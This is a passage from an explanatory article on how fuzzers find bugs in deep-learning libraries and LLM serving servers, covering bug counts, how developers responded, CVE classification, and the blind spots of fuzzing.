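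Those 31 bugs were in PyTorch 2.6.0 and 2.7.0. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of them, and 23 had been in the library for over three years. But only four produced wrong outputs and one produced wrong gradients. Seven were incorrect messages, and 14 were functions that behaved unexpectedly in some other way, for example by changing a global setting. TransFuzz also found 48 crashes: 25 in PyTorch, 4 in TensorFlow 2.18.0 and 19 in Huawei's MindSpore 2.3.0. The PyTorch run cost $89 in model fees.

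### What developers did with the reports

| Tool | Versions tested | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | TensorFlow 2.13.0, PyTorch 1.13.1 | 135 | 76 | 7 |
| DFUZZ | TensorFlow 2.15, PyTorch 2.2.1 | 37 | 27 | 8 |
| FUEL | Development versions from February 2025 | 104 | 93 | 53 |
| FlashFuzz | TensorFlow 2.19.0, PyTorch 2.7.0 | 47 | 41 | 8 |

(For DFUZZ, "confirmed" combines the 8 fixed bugs with 19 that developers had reproduced and were still investigating. The figures date from when each team wrote its paper.)

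PyTorch's developers rejected five reports from FUEL and four from FlashFuzz. The five from FUEL concerned numerical differences that the developers thought too small to fix. On their advice, FUEL's team raised its tolerance for such differences in later reports. The four from FlashFuzz described either documented behaviour or an acceptable difference between CPU and GPU. Developers rejected a report from Centaur, the tool described in *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026), for a similar reason, because two linear-algebra libraries round differently. Centaur found 26 bugs, of which developers had confirmed 18 and fixed one.

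Even experts can't always tell a bug from harmless rounding. PyTorch's developers gave one of TransFuzz's reports high priority because the compiler changed the gradients of an attention function. After several rounds of discussion, they decided the difference was acceptable.

In the combined results for DFUZZ, FUEL and FlashFuzz, PyTorch's developers had fixed 64 of 133 reported bugs (48%), compared with 5 of 55 (9%) for TensorFlow. Part of the gap may come from the types of bug. PyTorch's total includes many wrong results from its compiler, which its developers treat as urgent. Most of TensorFlow's bugs are crashes on unusual arguments, and its security policy no longer covers most of those.

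Developers also judge a bug by whether anyone would run into it. In *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that developers had ignored most of the defects from older tools that make random changes to whole models. The changed models often looked like nothing a user would build. The researchers then ran such tools on 23 models, including 11 chosen because they are widely used in industry, and added changes that imitate what model developers do. They found 39 defects, of which developers confirmed 31 and fixed eight.

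Finding a failure now costs much less than checking it. FUEL's evaluation used about $41 of model time. In FlashFuzz, checking each potential bug took 10 to 30 minutes, so the 47 reports alone took about 8 to 24 hours of work before any maintainer saw them.

### How many of the bugs are vulnerabilities

The papers use the word "vulnerability" loosely. Orion applies it to all 135 problems, and its search terms for past PyTorch "vulnerabilities" included "slow" and "unexpected output". Counting CVE numbers is stricter. FUEL's 104 reports received 14 and TransFuzz's 79 bugs received 12, about one in seven in each case.

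Those numbers are also a weak guide, because a CVE record doesn't require the project's agreement. Shaoyu Yang (shaoyuyoung), the first author of the FUEL paper, reported the wrong distances that became CVE-2025-46148. But the paper attaches that number to a different wrong result, which appears after a padding operation. Severity scores don't help much either. Seven of FUEL's CVEs have a score of 7.5, while none of TransFuzz's exceeds 4.8, although 11 of its 12 are crashes such as segmentation faults.

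A better test is whether a stranger could cause the failure through a program that people run. The bugs FUEL found usually need a particular combination of operators and a compiled model, and the model's developer chooses both. FlashFuzz describes three bugs in detail. One is a TensorFlow crash in an operator that updates weights during training, and few services expose that operator. Another is a GPU crash that depends on a layout setting, which the developer also chooses.

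The third is more plausible as an attack. PyTorch's `torch.combinations` lists every way of choosing $r$ items from $n$, but it first builds all $n^r$ ordered selections and discards most of them. Choosing three items from ten builds 1,000 selections to return 120, and the waste grows quickly with $r$. If a service let users set $r$, one request could exhaust its memory.

So probably only a small minority of these bugs meet the projects' current definitions of a vulnerability, but nobody can give a reliable number without tracing each function to the models and services that use it. The FlashFuzz team reports a crash only if it can reproduce it from Python, which shows that a programmer can reach the flaw but not whether any model or service uses the function. This filter also discards kernels whose missing checks are covered by the Python layer, even though a C++ program could call them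 directly.

### Leaks, races and unusual hardware

Fuzzing is good at finding failures that happen immediately, on every run and on the machine at hand. A slow memory leak causes no failure in a short test. Suppose a kernel leaked 56 bytes per call, as much as the leaked slice object in NumPy. FlashFuzz ran about 556,000 inputs per PyTorch function in ten minutes in its comparison with ACETest. At that speed the kernel would leak 31 MB, which is easy to overlook in a process that has loaded a deep-learning framework. Over the eight hours per function that FlashFuzz ran when searching for new bugs, the kernel would leak about 1.5 GB, which a fuzzer that tracked memory could notice.

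Longer runs would not find leaks in the code that connects Python to C. FlashFuzz calls the C++ functions directly, so it never runs the code where programmers count references by hand. The fuzzers described here also concentrate on deep-learning frameworks, but most of the leaks in the commit histories were in NumPy, SciPy and mlpack.

Race conditions are even harder to find, because most of these tools make one call at a time. Even when a test triggers a race, a team that reports only reproducible failures will probably discard the result.

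Hardware also limits what a fuzzer can reach. FUEL ran on Nvidia V100 cards and DFUZZ on a single RTX 3090, so neither would find a flaw in PyTorch's code for Apple's GPUs. An RTX 3090 has 24 GB of memory, enough for one tensor of $2^{32}$ 32-bit elements, which takes 17 GB, but not for an input and an output of that size. By default, FlashFuzz keeps each dimension to about 16, so even a rank-4 tensor would have at most 65,536 elements. This makes it fast but rules out overflows that need a large tensor.

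These gaps matter to framework maintainers. Mu, Wang and colleagues classified 3,000 reports that developers had marked as important, and the largest category, at 13%, was errors in the use of memory or GPU resources. Existing mutation-based tools were weakest at finding performance problems during training, which may take hours to appear.

### Fuzzing language-model servers

When a program serves language models to many users at once, fuzzing it also means testing timing. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer for vLLM and SGLang, two widely used servers. Both handle several requests together and keep a KV cache of intermediate results for text they have already processed, so that requests with the same beginning can share them. A mistake in the sharing can mix up two users' data.

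A test in GRIEF is a timed sequence of requests. The fuzzer changes when requests start, overlap or stop, and sometimes joins parts of two sequences. It checks for crashes, long delays and corrupted output, then replays suspicious cases under controlled conditions. Language models can legitimately give slightly different answers, so GRIEF finds the first word fragment where the two outputs differ and dismisses the case as rounding if the original fragment was almost as likely as the new one. This tolerance rule is like FUEL's, but applies to probabilities.

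After eight hours on each server with a small model, the team reported 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers had confirmed 10, and two had CVE numbers. The breakdown by type covers only 13:

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One request's data affects another's output | 7 | 7 |
| One request slows or stalls the others | 4 | 2 |
| The server crashes or hangs | 2 | 1 |

In one vLLM case, a valid request made other users wait more than 1,300 times as long for the first word of their answers. In an SGLang case, individually acceptable requests formed an invalid batch. The server aborted some time after the request that caused the failure, so its log contained little evidence of the cause.

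These are much easier to classify as vulnerabilities than most crashes in a tensor library, because the attacker in the team's threat model is an ordinary client who sends well-formed requests through the documented interface, and the victims are other clients. GRIEF can also reach some timing-dependent flaws that tools making one call at a time can't reach. It is still likely to miss the rarest ones, because the team reports a cache irregularity only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the replays.
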